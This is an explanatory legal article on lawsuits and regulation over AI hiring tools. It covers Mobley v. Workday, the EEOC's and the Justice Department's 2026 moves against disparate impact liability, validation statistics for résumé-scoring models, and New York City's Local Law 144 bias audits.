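Mobley had no data about other applicants in 2024, but Lin thought his own record was enough to support an inference of disparate impact. She likened his hundred rejections through the same software to one employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him.

The comparison is generous. A hundred different people have different weaknesses, which tend to average out, but Mobley sent out the same work history each time. Figures that emerged later give a rough idea of how surprising his record is. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6%. If each of Mobley's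 applications had independently had that chance, the probability of a hundred failures in a row would have been

(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.0004

or about 4 in 10,000. But if something about his résumé, fair or unfair, had cut his chance to 2% each time, the probability would have been 13%. The record suggests that employers or their software found him less attractive than the average applicant, without showing why. It was enough at this stage because a complaint only has to be plausible. At trial, the plaintiffs will have to compare groups.

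### The age collective

By 2025, four other people over 40 had joined Mobley, each with hundreds of applications and almost no interviews. The plaintiffs asked to bring the age claim as a collective action, a procedure borrowed from federal wage law. Each member has to opt in, whereas most class actions for damages include people unless they opt out. The plaintiffs first need preliminary certification, which allows them to notify people who might join. To get it, they have to show little more than that the members plausibly have a central issue in common.

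Lin granted preliminary collective certification in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and produced something other than a recommendation to hire. The result must also have reached the employer, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

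Workday replied that it doesn't recommend anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Lin thought a "low" could well count as a denied recommendation, and left the parties to work out where to draw the line. She was also not persuaded by the argument that customers can switch the AI features off. Applicants to customers that had done so weren't in the collective. Neither were applicants to customers that had set all the screening criteria themselves, since Workday was then in the position of the spreadsheet maker.

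Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin answered that the size of an alleged wrong is no reason to withhold notice of it. HR Dive reported that Workday later had to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled AI features, so that the administrator could check who was eligible. More than 15,000 people have since opted in.

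### Why age claims are harder

Disparate impact claims are easier to defend against under the age statute than under Title VII. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the age statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the statute allows a practice based on a "reasonable factor other than age", which need not be necessary. A plaintiff also cannot defeat this defense by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose a model ranks candidates higher if they learned a programming language in the past three years, and older applicants lose out. The defendant would only have to persuade the court that this criterion was reasonable, whereas a Title VII defendant facing a similar disparity by race would have to show business necessity.

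The defendant has to prove that the factor it relied on was reasonable. The Supreme Court put this burden of persuasion on the employer in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), where managers had scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills to decide whom to lay off, and 30 of the 31 salaried employees who lost their jobs were 40 or older. The burden could matter a good deal for a tool whose workings nobody can inspect, because the defendant has to identify the factor before it can argue that the factor was reasonable.

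Two other differences favour defendants. The 1991 Act did not give age plaintiffs the exception for practices whose elements cannot be separated, so they must still isolate a particular practice as *Wards Cove* required. In a disparate-treatment case over age, the plaintiff must also prove that the decision would have gone the other way without age as a factor, not just that age was a motivating factor.

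In some parts of the country, job applicants cannot bring age claims for disparate impact. The relevant clause of the federal age discrimination law forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. Title VII's matching clause mentions applicants as well as employees. In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, ruled that the age clause protects only people who already work for the employer. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed in *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019). Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer, had applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience, and the company hired a 29-year-old. People who read the clause the other way point to the words "any individual". They also argue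 that it would be odd for a law against age discrimination to let an employer screen out older applicants with a rule it could not use on its staff.

Lin took the opposite reading in March 2026. Workday had pointed to bills Congress never passed that would have expressly covered applicants, but Lin wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments, according to HR Dive. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing sums up the ruling as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She thinks Workday's arguments were weak and suspects it was trying to delay the case. She understates the strength of Workday's position, since two full appeals courts have reached the conclusion it wanted. In July, Lin refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. For now, applicants in Chicago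 or Miami can join a claim in San Francisco that they probably couldn't bring at home, but the whole collective fails if the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with the other two courts.

### California law and disability proxies

Several plaintiffs who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there also sued under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin dismissed those claims in March because nothing in the complaint tied these plaintiffs to the state. They amended it to allege that Workday designs, trains and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and in June she let the claims proceed. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under California law if its customer wasn't. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Lin rejected this because an agent in California can be directly liable for its own discrimination. If that holds, a vendor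 based in California may be liable under the state's law for discrimination against applicants across the country, however the federal doctrine develops.

The same ruling kept alive a disability claim by a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer. In March, Lin had dismissed an earlier version that did not explain how a screening tool could detect either condition. The new version points to proxies, such as employment gaps that suggest treatment and recovery. A tool could plausibly disadvantage disabled people this way, but the ruling barely addresses the theory's merits. Workday argued only that the plaintiff had no permission to add it. Lin dismissed on procedural grounds a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

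### Workday's tests and its customers' data

The plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' applicant data and the results of its own bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied both requests on May 29, 2026.

Beeler held that the bias tests are privileged because Workday's lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs objected that Workday cites its testing in public, for instance in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler replied that merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday can therefore tell reporters that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups, while withholding the results from the plaintiffs. However, Beeler noted that Workday had not used the tests for business purposes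 or submitted the data to a regulator, so a vendor that tests to improve its product or satisfy a bias audit law would have a weaker claim to privilege.

The applicant data belong to the employers. Workday's contracts let it disclose the data under a court order. In 2025 Lin cited that exception as a reason to expect that Workday could get the data it needed to notify people. Beeler later held that the exception did not give Workday "control" of the data under the discovery rules, because Workday has no right to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs have to subpoena employers one by one, and some have told them to ask Workday. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) observes that the ruling depended almost entirely on contract language, which other vendors can copy.

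The plaintiffs did get Workday's reports to the government on the race and sex of its workforce. Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, so the reports may show whether it had reason to notice a disparity. They are a poor substitute for scores, because a workforce report counts a company's employees and omits any applicants its software rejected.

### One practice or three

The plaintiffs' motion for class certification was due in January 2026. A week before the deadline, they asked for six more months, blaming Workday for late and incomplete disclosures. Lin put much of the blame on their lawyers, who she said appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". The plaintiffs filed the motion on September 14, seeking nationwide classes for discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday responded with one filing that opposed those classes and another that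 asked Lin to break up the age collective.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three different features:

| Feature | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting | Workday |
| Spotlight | Measures how well an application fits an open position | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
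| Fetch | Suggests past applicants to recruiters | HiredScore |

The two companies trained the features on different data, and each customer decides which ones to turn on and how to configure them. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

Both sides can find support in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart as a class. Local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions at their own discretion, so there was no common practice to challenge. But the Court also repeated that applicants who had all taken the same biased test could sue together. The plaintiffs say Workday's AI is such a test, while Workday says it offers three tests to more than 11,500 organisations, whose recruiters can ignore the results.

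Workday has the stronger argument about the three features. Lin accepted a single "AI recommendation system" in 2025, but she was applying a lenient standard and said Workday could later present evidence that the system wasn't unified. Features that customers can switch on separately are separable almost by definition, so even Title VII's exception for inseparable elements would be hard to use. Fetch fits especially badly with the others, because a low Spotlight score hurts an applicant's chances at a job he applied for, while being overlooked by Fetch means he isn't invited to be considered for a different job. The plaintiffs could ask for a separate class for each feature. Each class would be smaller, but Candidate Skills Match alone would still be one tool applied to a great many people.

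How employers configure the software is a harder issue. Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. This argument has some merit, because a recruiter who opens only the applications marked "strong" has let the software reject everyone else, whereas one who reads every résumé has delegated very little. But Lin has already held that a tool can take part in a decision without making it. If low scores reduce the chance of an interview on average, the plaintiffs can show a common effect even though some recruiters ignored the scores.

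The plaintiffs' statistical evidence looks like their weakest point. Workday says that their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs cite 356 million applications, but that figure measures the size of the case, not whether any group fared worse. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

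This comparison undermines the declarations, because an applicant who fares just as badly without the software can't easily blame it. With complete data, though, the same comparison could become the plaintiffs' best evidence. Suppose Black applicants reach interviews at 95% of the white rate where a feature is off and at 75% where it is on. If the two sets of employers were otherwise similar, the feature would be the likely cause of the difference. To make this comparison, the plaintiffs would need race and outcome data from hundreds of companies.

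Workday similarly argues that, for the great majority of the age collective's 15,000 members, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. That would be a serious gap at this stage, when the court looks at evidence instead of allegations. But the gap is partly due to a lack of access to records, since Workday told Lin in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match result if the customer agreed. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, but few will find that worth the cost.

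Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

It is unclear whether any of the three features is a language model. Language models are good at extracting skills from a résumé and matching them to a job, but older software did this too, and the age claim goes back to 2020, before most employers had heard of language models. The agency ruling doesn't depend on the answer, because Lin looked at what the tool does for the employer, not how it works. The answer matters more for proof, because a vendor that updates its language model every few months could argue that six years of applicants faced a dozen different tests.

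### Kistler and Harper

Two newer lawsuits avoid some of these difficulties. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court under credit-reporting law. They say that when Eightfold compiles information about applicants and scores them for employers, it produces consumer reports, like a background-check company. If so, Eightfold would have to make sure that applicants get notice, can see their reports and can correct mistakes. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that Eightfold disadvantaged any protected group, so they need no group statistics. If they win, applicants could obtain some of the information that the *Mobley* plaintiffs have struggled to get.

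In August 2025, Arshon Harper sued an employer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, in federal court in Michigan without a lawyer. Harper, who is Black, says he applied for about 150 technology jobs there and got one interview. He blames AI in the company's applicant-tracking software, which he says used proxies for race such as postcodes and colleges, and he alleges both disparate treatment and disparate impact. His evidence has the same statistical weakness as Mobley's, because it consists of repeated applications by one person. But he doesn't need an agency theory to sue an employer, and Sirius XM can't argue that its applicants' data belong to someone else.

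## The EEOC and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion

When a worker files a charge, the EEOC can subpoena the employer's applicant records before any lawsuit begins. The *Mobley* plaintiffs have spent years asking for records of this kind. Until recently, the agency was preparing to use its subpoena power to investigate hiring software, but in 2025 it stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. In June 2026, a Justice Department opinion gave it a constitutional argument for stopping. If courts accept that argument, private plaintiffs will also find these claims much harder to win.

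### From guidance to retreat

In May 2023, the EEOC, then chaired by Charlotte Burrows, published guidance on adverse impact in software, algorithms and artificial intelligence. It treated a résumé screener as a selection procedure like any other, so an employer could check it with the four-fifths rule. Under the guidance, an employer could be liable for a vendor's tool, even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool had no disparate impact, and for passing over a less discriminatory version it had considered during development. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, describes this work as applying existing law. In her view, the Civil Rights Act's test for every screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

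The agency's best-known software case, against iTutorGroup, had little to do with that guidance. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and in 2020 it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in August 2023.

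The program in this case only compared birth dates with a cut-off, so it barely counts as AI, though many people call this the first AI discrimination settlement. The EEOC claimed disparate treatment because somebody had chosen the cut-off ages. It needed no group statistics to bring that claim and could bring the same case today.

President Trump removed Burrows from the commission in January 2025, and the new acting chair, Andrea Lucas, took the AI guidance off the agency's website. The document was technical assistance, not a rule, so removing it did not change anyone's legal duties. In April, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes the order's aim of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

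The EEOC halted its investigations of disparate impact charges and stopped reimbursing state and local agencies for handling them (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026, *The EEOC's Identity Crisis*). It also dropped disparate impact cases already in court, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. One was a suit against the convenience-store chain Sheetz over criminal background checks.

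A worker whose charge the EEOC closes can still sue within 90 days of receiving the agency's notice, but loses the agency's investigation. This loss is greater for someone rejected by a language model than for most workers, because the evidence consists of other people's scores, which the employer has.

More withdrawals followed in 2026. HR Dive reported that the EEOC's new enforcement plan, which runs through 2029, calls for a crackdown on disparate impact theories. In October the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, according to Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the annual workforce reports that larger employers file, and in July it opened a month of public comment on the proposal. These reports are often the only figures on race that an employer compiles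 in a standard form, and the *Mobley* plaintiffs obtained Workday's.

The largest item is the 1978 Uniform Guidelines. In October the EEOC sent its planned rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. There was no report of a final rule by early December, so the Guidelines appear to remain in place.

National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes a separate proposal to end the Guidelines' recordkeeping rules. Employers would no longer have to keep validation documents, or records that allow an analysis of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. This could hurt plaintiffs more than losing the four-fifths rule, because even if a court used another measure of disparity, it could not calculate selection rates if employers had not kept the records.

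### What validation requires

Without the Guidelines, an employer still has to prove job-relatedness, because the statute requires it. According to the National Law Review article, it is an open question whether courts will keep treating the Guidelines' validation principles as persuasive. They probably will for a while, since decades of cases rely on those principles and there is no official replacement.

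Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a selection procedure by showing that its results correlate with job performance (criterion-related validity), that it samples the work itself (content validity), or that it measures a characteristic the job requires (construct validity). An employer can't substitute a vendor's reputation, sales literature or customer testimonials for this evidence. It may use a validity study done elsewhere only if the people in that study did substantially the same work.

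Content validity suits a narrow use of a language model, such as checking résumés for a forklift licence when the job requires one. A score for "overall fit" doesn't sample any part of the work, and construct validity is no easier to show because nobody can say what characteristic the score measures. An employer that uses such a score will therefore mostly depend on criterion-related evidence.

Suppose an insurer wants to validate a model that scores résumés from 0 to 100 for the job of claims handler. It first analyses the job and defines good performance, perhaps as accurate decisions and few reopened claims. It then locks the model version, prompt and settings. The quickest study uses people already in the job. The insurer finds the résumés that 200 claims handlers sent when they applied, has the model score them, and compares the scores with performance ratings from supervisors who haven't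 seen the scores.

Say the correlation is 0.25. To check that this isn't luck, the insurer calculates

t = 0.25 × √(200 − 2) / √(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 3.6

A value above about 2 meets the 5% significance standard that the Guidelines generally use. With only 40 claims handlers, the same correlation would give a value of 1.6, which falls short of that standard. Many small employers could not validate even a very good model this way on their own.

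Even in the larger study, a correlation of 0.25 means that the score accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance (0.25 squared), which is weak support for ranking applicants who are two points apart. The insurer also has to compare groups where its sample is large enough. If Black claims handlers score eight points lower than white ones but do the job equally well, the procedure is unfair under the Guidelines, and the insurer has to change or replace it. The insurer must also look for alternatives, and if another prompt is about as valid with a smaller disparity, it should use that one. Everyone in the study was good enough to be hired, so the results provide little information about the weakest applicants.

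The 1978 Guidelines don't address what happens to a validity study when a vendor replaces the model. They say only that there is no absolute rule for when a study goes out of date, and that changes in the job and the labour market are relevant. The sensible reading is that a new model is a new procedure until somebody shows otherwise, because the study tested scores that the tool no longer produces.

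A vendor might answer that the new scores closely match the old ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the two versions' scores correlate at 0.9, and the old scores correlated with performance at 0.25, the new correlation with performance can lie anywhere in the range

0.9 × 0.25 ± √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.25²)) ≈ 0.23 ± 0.42

That runs from about −0.20 to 0.65. The extremes are unlikely, but a model could agree closely with its predecessor and still lack what made the predecessor useful.

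The better check is to run the new model on the original 200 résumés and compare its scores with the same performance ratings. This would cost about two dollars at the GPT-4o prices mentioned earlier, and it has an advantage over revalidating a paper test because nobody has to sit the test again. The insurer should also rerun a recent applicant pool to see whether the impact ratio has changed. Its contract needs to give it notice of updates and keep the old version available while it tests the new one. It should also hold back some employees' data, because the best of twenty prompts tried on the same 200 people may look valid by chance.

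Most employers that buy a screening tool probably do nothing like this. The Justice Department thinks the law shouldn't ask them to.

### The opinion of June 9, 2026

In February 2026 Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The office answered on June 9 that they are not, but argued that the provisions can be constitutional if they are read much more narrowly.

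The Office reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability has a reason to watch its racial numbers and adjust its decisions to fix them. Adjusting a decision because of race is disparate treatment. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office argues that it also forbids a law that pushes private employers into doing so. The Office therefore concludes that disparate impact is acceptable only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

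The Office derives three limits from this. Tests and other selection procedures are presumed to be job related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity, and the complaint must allege facts that support this. The plaintiff must also prove that an available alternative would be equally effective, taking its cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

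The Office argues that the Guidelines require far more for validation than the statute does. It counts 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines call essential for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. It also objects that the Guidelines bring race into almost every hiring decision, because an employer often can't know whether a practice has a disparate impact until it sorts the results by race. The Office has a point about the paperwork. Its objection about race is hard to accept for language models, because comparing results by group is the main way to discover that a model has learned to penalise one.

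The opinion doesn't extend to age claims, because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones, so it doesn't directly help Workday against the age collective action. Plaintiffs can still use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. The Office also says that disparate impact protects white people and men on the same terms as everyone else. They could bring claims, given the experiments in which models favoured women and Black candidates, but they would face the same stricter requirements as other plaintiffs.

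### Ricci and Callais

The Office's main illustration is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted promotion to lieutenant or captain. Of the 43 white candidates for lieutenant, 25 passed, compared with 6 of the 19 Black candidates and 3 of the 15 Hispanic ones. The impact ratio for Black candidates was about 0.54. Under the city's rules, only the top ten scorers could fill the eight vacancies for lieutenant, and all ten were white. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results of both exams. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 of them white and one Hispanic, sued.

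The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four, holding that New Haven's decision to discard the test results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do that only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large statistical gap isn't enough, because an employer is liable only if the test isn't job related or if the employer refuses an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven had little evidence of either. The firm that wrote the exams had interviewed and observed firefighters to find out what the jobs involved. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may still consider how to design one that is fair to everyone. It did not address how far that permission covers a vendor that corrects a model.

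The Office fairly reads *Ricci* as proof of the pressure it describes, since the city had a defensible test and abandoned it anyway. But the Court also addressed that pressure by making it unlawful for an employer to discard test results because of race without strong evidence that it would otherwise face disparate impact liability. An employer with a properly validated test now has good reason to keep the results. For its constitutional argument, the Office relies on a solo concurrence in which Justice Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection." The majority expressly left the constitutional question open.

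The Office finds more recent support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that section to prohibit certain discriminatory results. The Supreme Court held that it imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office proposes to update *Griggs* in the same way. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* describes this as extending to Title VII the Court's method of avoiding constitutional problems.

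The parallel is serious because both statutes set a test based on results, and both raise the worry that people will use race to satisfy it. But their wording differs. The Office itself calls the terms of section 2 vague, and a court can narrow vague terms. The 1991 Act explicitly requires the employer to prove job-relatedness, and presuming that tests are job related comes close to relieving the employer of that burden. The Office also has to add the words "an equally effective" in brackets before "alternative employment practice" when it quotes the statute's third step. A court that shared the constitutional worry but found the text too clear to narrow would have to strike the provision down, which is a much bigger step.

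### The former EEOC leaders' reply

On July 1 a group of former EEOC officials, including Burrows and another former chair, Jenny Yang, published a reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. The Office describes Title VII as a ban on acting from a forbidden motive. The former officials answer that since 1964 the statute has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which refers to effects. That is a good answer, although the same clause contains the words "because of such individual's race", which the Office can use to support its reading. The text Congress added in 1991 is stronger support for the former officials' position.

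The former leaders say that the Supreme Court has applied both halves of Title VII for decades without finding a conflict with equal protection. That claim is a little too strong, because in *Ricci* the Court saw tension between the two halves and avoided the constitutional question. Their objection that the Office offers no evidence that employers generally respond to disparate impact law by making race-based decisions is more persuasive, since New Haven, the employer in *Ricci*, is only one example. They also argue that *Callais*, a redistricting case, is too remote from hiring to support a change in employment law.

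Their argument about burdens is both textual and practical. If every selection procedure is presumed to be job related, an employer has little reason to find out whether its own procedure works. They think this matters especially for AI, where they call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails", and they suspect the opinion would let employers use screening tools that nobody has validated. The experiments on language models support the concern. A model's output can change with dialect, wording or a candidate's place in a list, and an employer that never has to check for these effects will not learn of them.

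### One claim under both readings

Suppose the insurer skipped the validation study. It had 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants for claims handler jobs, and the model passed 40% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants, a gap that chance would almost never produce. The insurer had prompted the model to score overall fit based on experience, skills and education. A rejected Black applicant sues. Her expert later finds that with a prompt listing five specific skills, the model would have passed 38% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants.

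At the start, she knows only that she and perhaps a few others were turned down. Judge Lin let Mobley proceed on little more than that. The Office would require her to allege facts showing that the model's screen caused a racial disparity. Those facts are in the insurer's files, so her case could well end at that stage.

If she gets the data, the difference in pass rates at a single stage would normally be enough for a prima facie case under the established reading. The Office would also require her to rule out outside causes. The insurer might show that its white applicants had more years of experience on average, and argue that the model merely reflected this. It is unclear how strictly the Office would apply this requirement. Applied in full, it would have defeated the plaintiffs in *Griggs*, where the gap in high school diplomas came from North Carolina's schools and not from Duke Power.

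The insurer must then justify the screen. Under the established reading it fails to do so, because it has no evidence that the scores relate to job performance. It succeeds under the Office's reading, because scoring applicants on experience, skills and education is plainly a rational way to choose claims handlers.

Under the established reading, the alternative prompt would matter only if the insurer had validated its tool. The plaintiff could then win by showing that the insurer refuses to adopt a prompt that serves it about as well. The Office would require proof that the new prompt is equally effective. Nobody can prove that without performance data on both prompts, so the insurer would benefit from never having done a validation study.

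| Stage | Established reading | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A plausible inference of disparity is enough | Likely dismissal without facts on causation |
| Cause of the gap | Pass rates at the screen suffice | Plaintiff must also exclude outside causes |
| Justification | Insurer has no proof and loses | A rational purpose is enough and the insurer wins |
| Alternative | Decisive only if the tool is validated | Plaintiff must prove equal effectiveness and cost |

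The result could change if the expert found that the model's rule was arbitrary, for instance that it marked applicants down for features of African American English that have nothing to do with handling claims. The Office accepts that a practice with no plausible link to the job can create liability, but it also says that liability is for practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. For Duke Power's managers, those two ideas might have led to the same result. But an insurer that doesn't know what its model has learned can use an arbitrary screen without intending to discriminate, and the Office doesn't explain which idea applies in that case.

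### What the opinion cannot do

Only Congress can amend Title VII, and only courts can settle what it means in a lawsuit. A judge may find the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion persuasive but is not bound by it. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), an explainer by the National Women's Law Center and other groups, notes that a federal court in California rejected another of the Office's interpretations in March 2026, in a dispute over funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Justice Department told businesses that they could use aptitude tests and background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because the results differ by group. Employers cannot safely rely on this advice, because rejected applicants can still sue them.

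The opinion is binding within the government, but lawyers differ on which agencies it binds. Epstein Becker Green says that it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says that it binds all federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the civil service, acted on the opinion by removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

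The opinion may matter most as a draft of the argument employers will make in court. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* see it as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. The 1991 Act now contains the *Griggs* test, so the Court would have to narrow the Act or strike part of it down, not just overrule *Griggs*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII Is Unconstitutional*, a blog post that welcomes the opinion, predicts another route. The EEOC might sue a company that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact liability, and the company's defence would raise the constitutional question.

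The EEOC can directly affect private suits through section 713(b) of Title VII, which protects an employer that relies in good faith on the commission's written interpretation, even if a court later finds that interpretation wrong. DirectEmployers (2026) explains that employers lost this defence for new affirmative action plans when the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on them in June. Nor does the defence cover an employer that stops validating its screening model in reliance on the Justice Department's opinion, because the commission didn't issue that opinion. If the EEOC adopted the same reading in a formal interpretation, employers could invoke it against private plaintiffs under Title VII, though not under state law.

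## New York City's bias audit law, Local Law 144

Local Law 144, a 2021 New York City ordinance, requires employers that screen applicants with software to have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by race and sex every year, and to publish the figures. Title VII has no such requirement, and because this one comes from city law, the EEOC's retreat from disparate impact does not remove it. Published audits could give rejected applicants the group figures that Mobley lacked when he sued. But few employers have published one, and the figures the law requires can miss large disparities.

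### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. It covers them only when the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The law covers screening at any stage as well as the final choice, as long as the job is at least partly in a city office or is a remote job attached to one.

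The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains most of the detail of the law. Under this rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

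Suppose two banks buy the same language model to score résumés. The first interviews the fifty highest scorers. The second gives the model's score 30% of the weight, a written test 30% and a recruiter's reading of the résumé 40%. Local Law 144 covers the first bank but not the second, even though the score may decide many close cases there. Few recruiters work with explicit percentages. If a recruiter glances at a score before reading the résumé, nobody can say how much it counted, so the employer in effect decides for itself whether the law applies.

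The law probably doesn't cover most generated summaries, because a summary is not obviously a prediction or a classification, but it probably does cover one that ends with "strong candidate, recommend interview." Under the department's June 2023 guidance, the law also doesn't cover searching a résumé bank or inviting people to apply. That seems to exclude Workday's Fetch feature, which suggests past applicants for new openings.

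### What the employer must do

The audit must be no more than a year old whenever the employer uses the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers, but only the employer is responsible if there isn't one.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. At least ten business days before it uses the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A standing notice on the website meets this requirement.

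The notice required under Local Law 144 must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but the rule does not require the employer to provide an alternative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this as a right to "opt out" of the tool. A disabled applicant may be entitled to an accommodation under other laws.

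A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of how employers responded to the law, puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 for each of 365 days. The total could be higher because missing notices are separate violations. If the city counted a violation for each applicant who wasn't notified, the penalties for a thousand applicants could reach about $1.5 million. Applicants cannot sue over a missing audit or notice, but Local Law 144 does not affect their rights under discrimination law.

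### How the audit measures a disparity

The rule has three formulas:

selection rate = applicants in the group who advance / all applicants in the group

scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median / all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's rate / the highest rate of any group

The auditor uses selection rates if the tool sorts applicants into those who advance and those who don't. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses scoring rates, which are the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

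The department's first worked example shows why ratios for combinations of race and sex are useful, but also that they can depend on very few people. Among the 2,571 applicants, 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants advance, a ratio of 0.84. When each race is divided by sex, the ratio is 0.81 for Black men and 0.79 for Native American women, the only figure below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But there are only 17 Native American women, 7 of whom advance. If one more had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.90.

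The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as these 17 women. The summary must still give the group's size and rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio.

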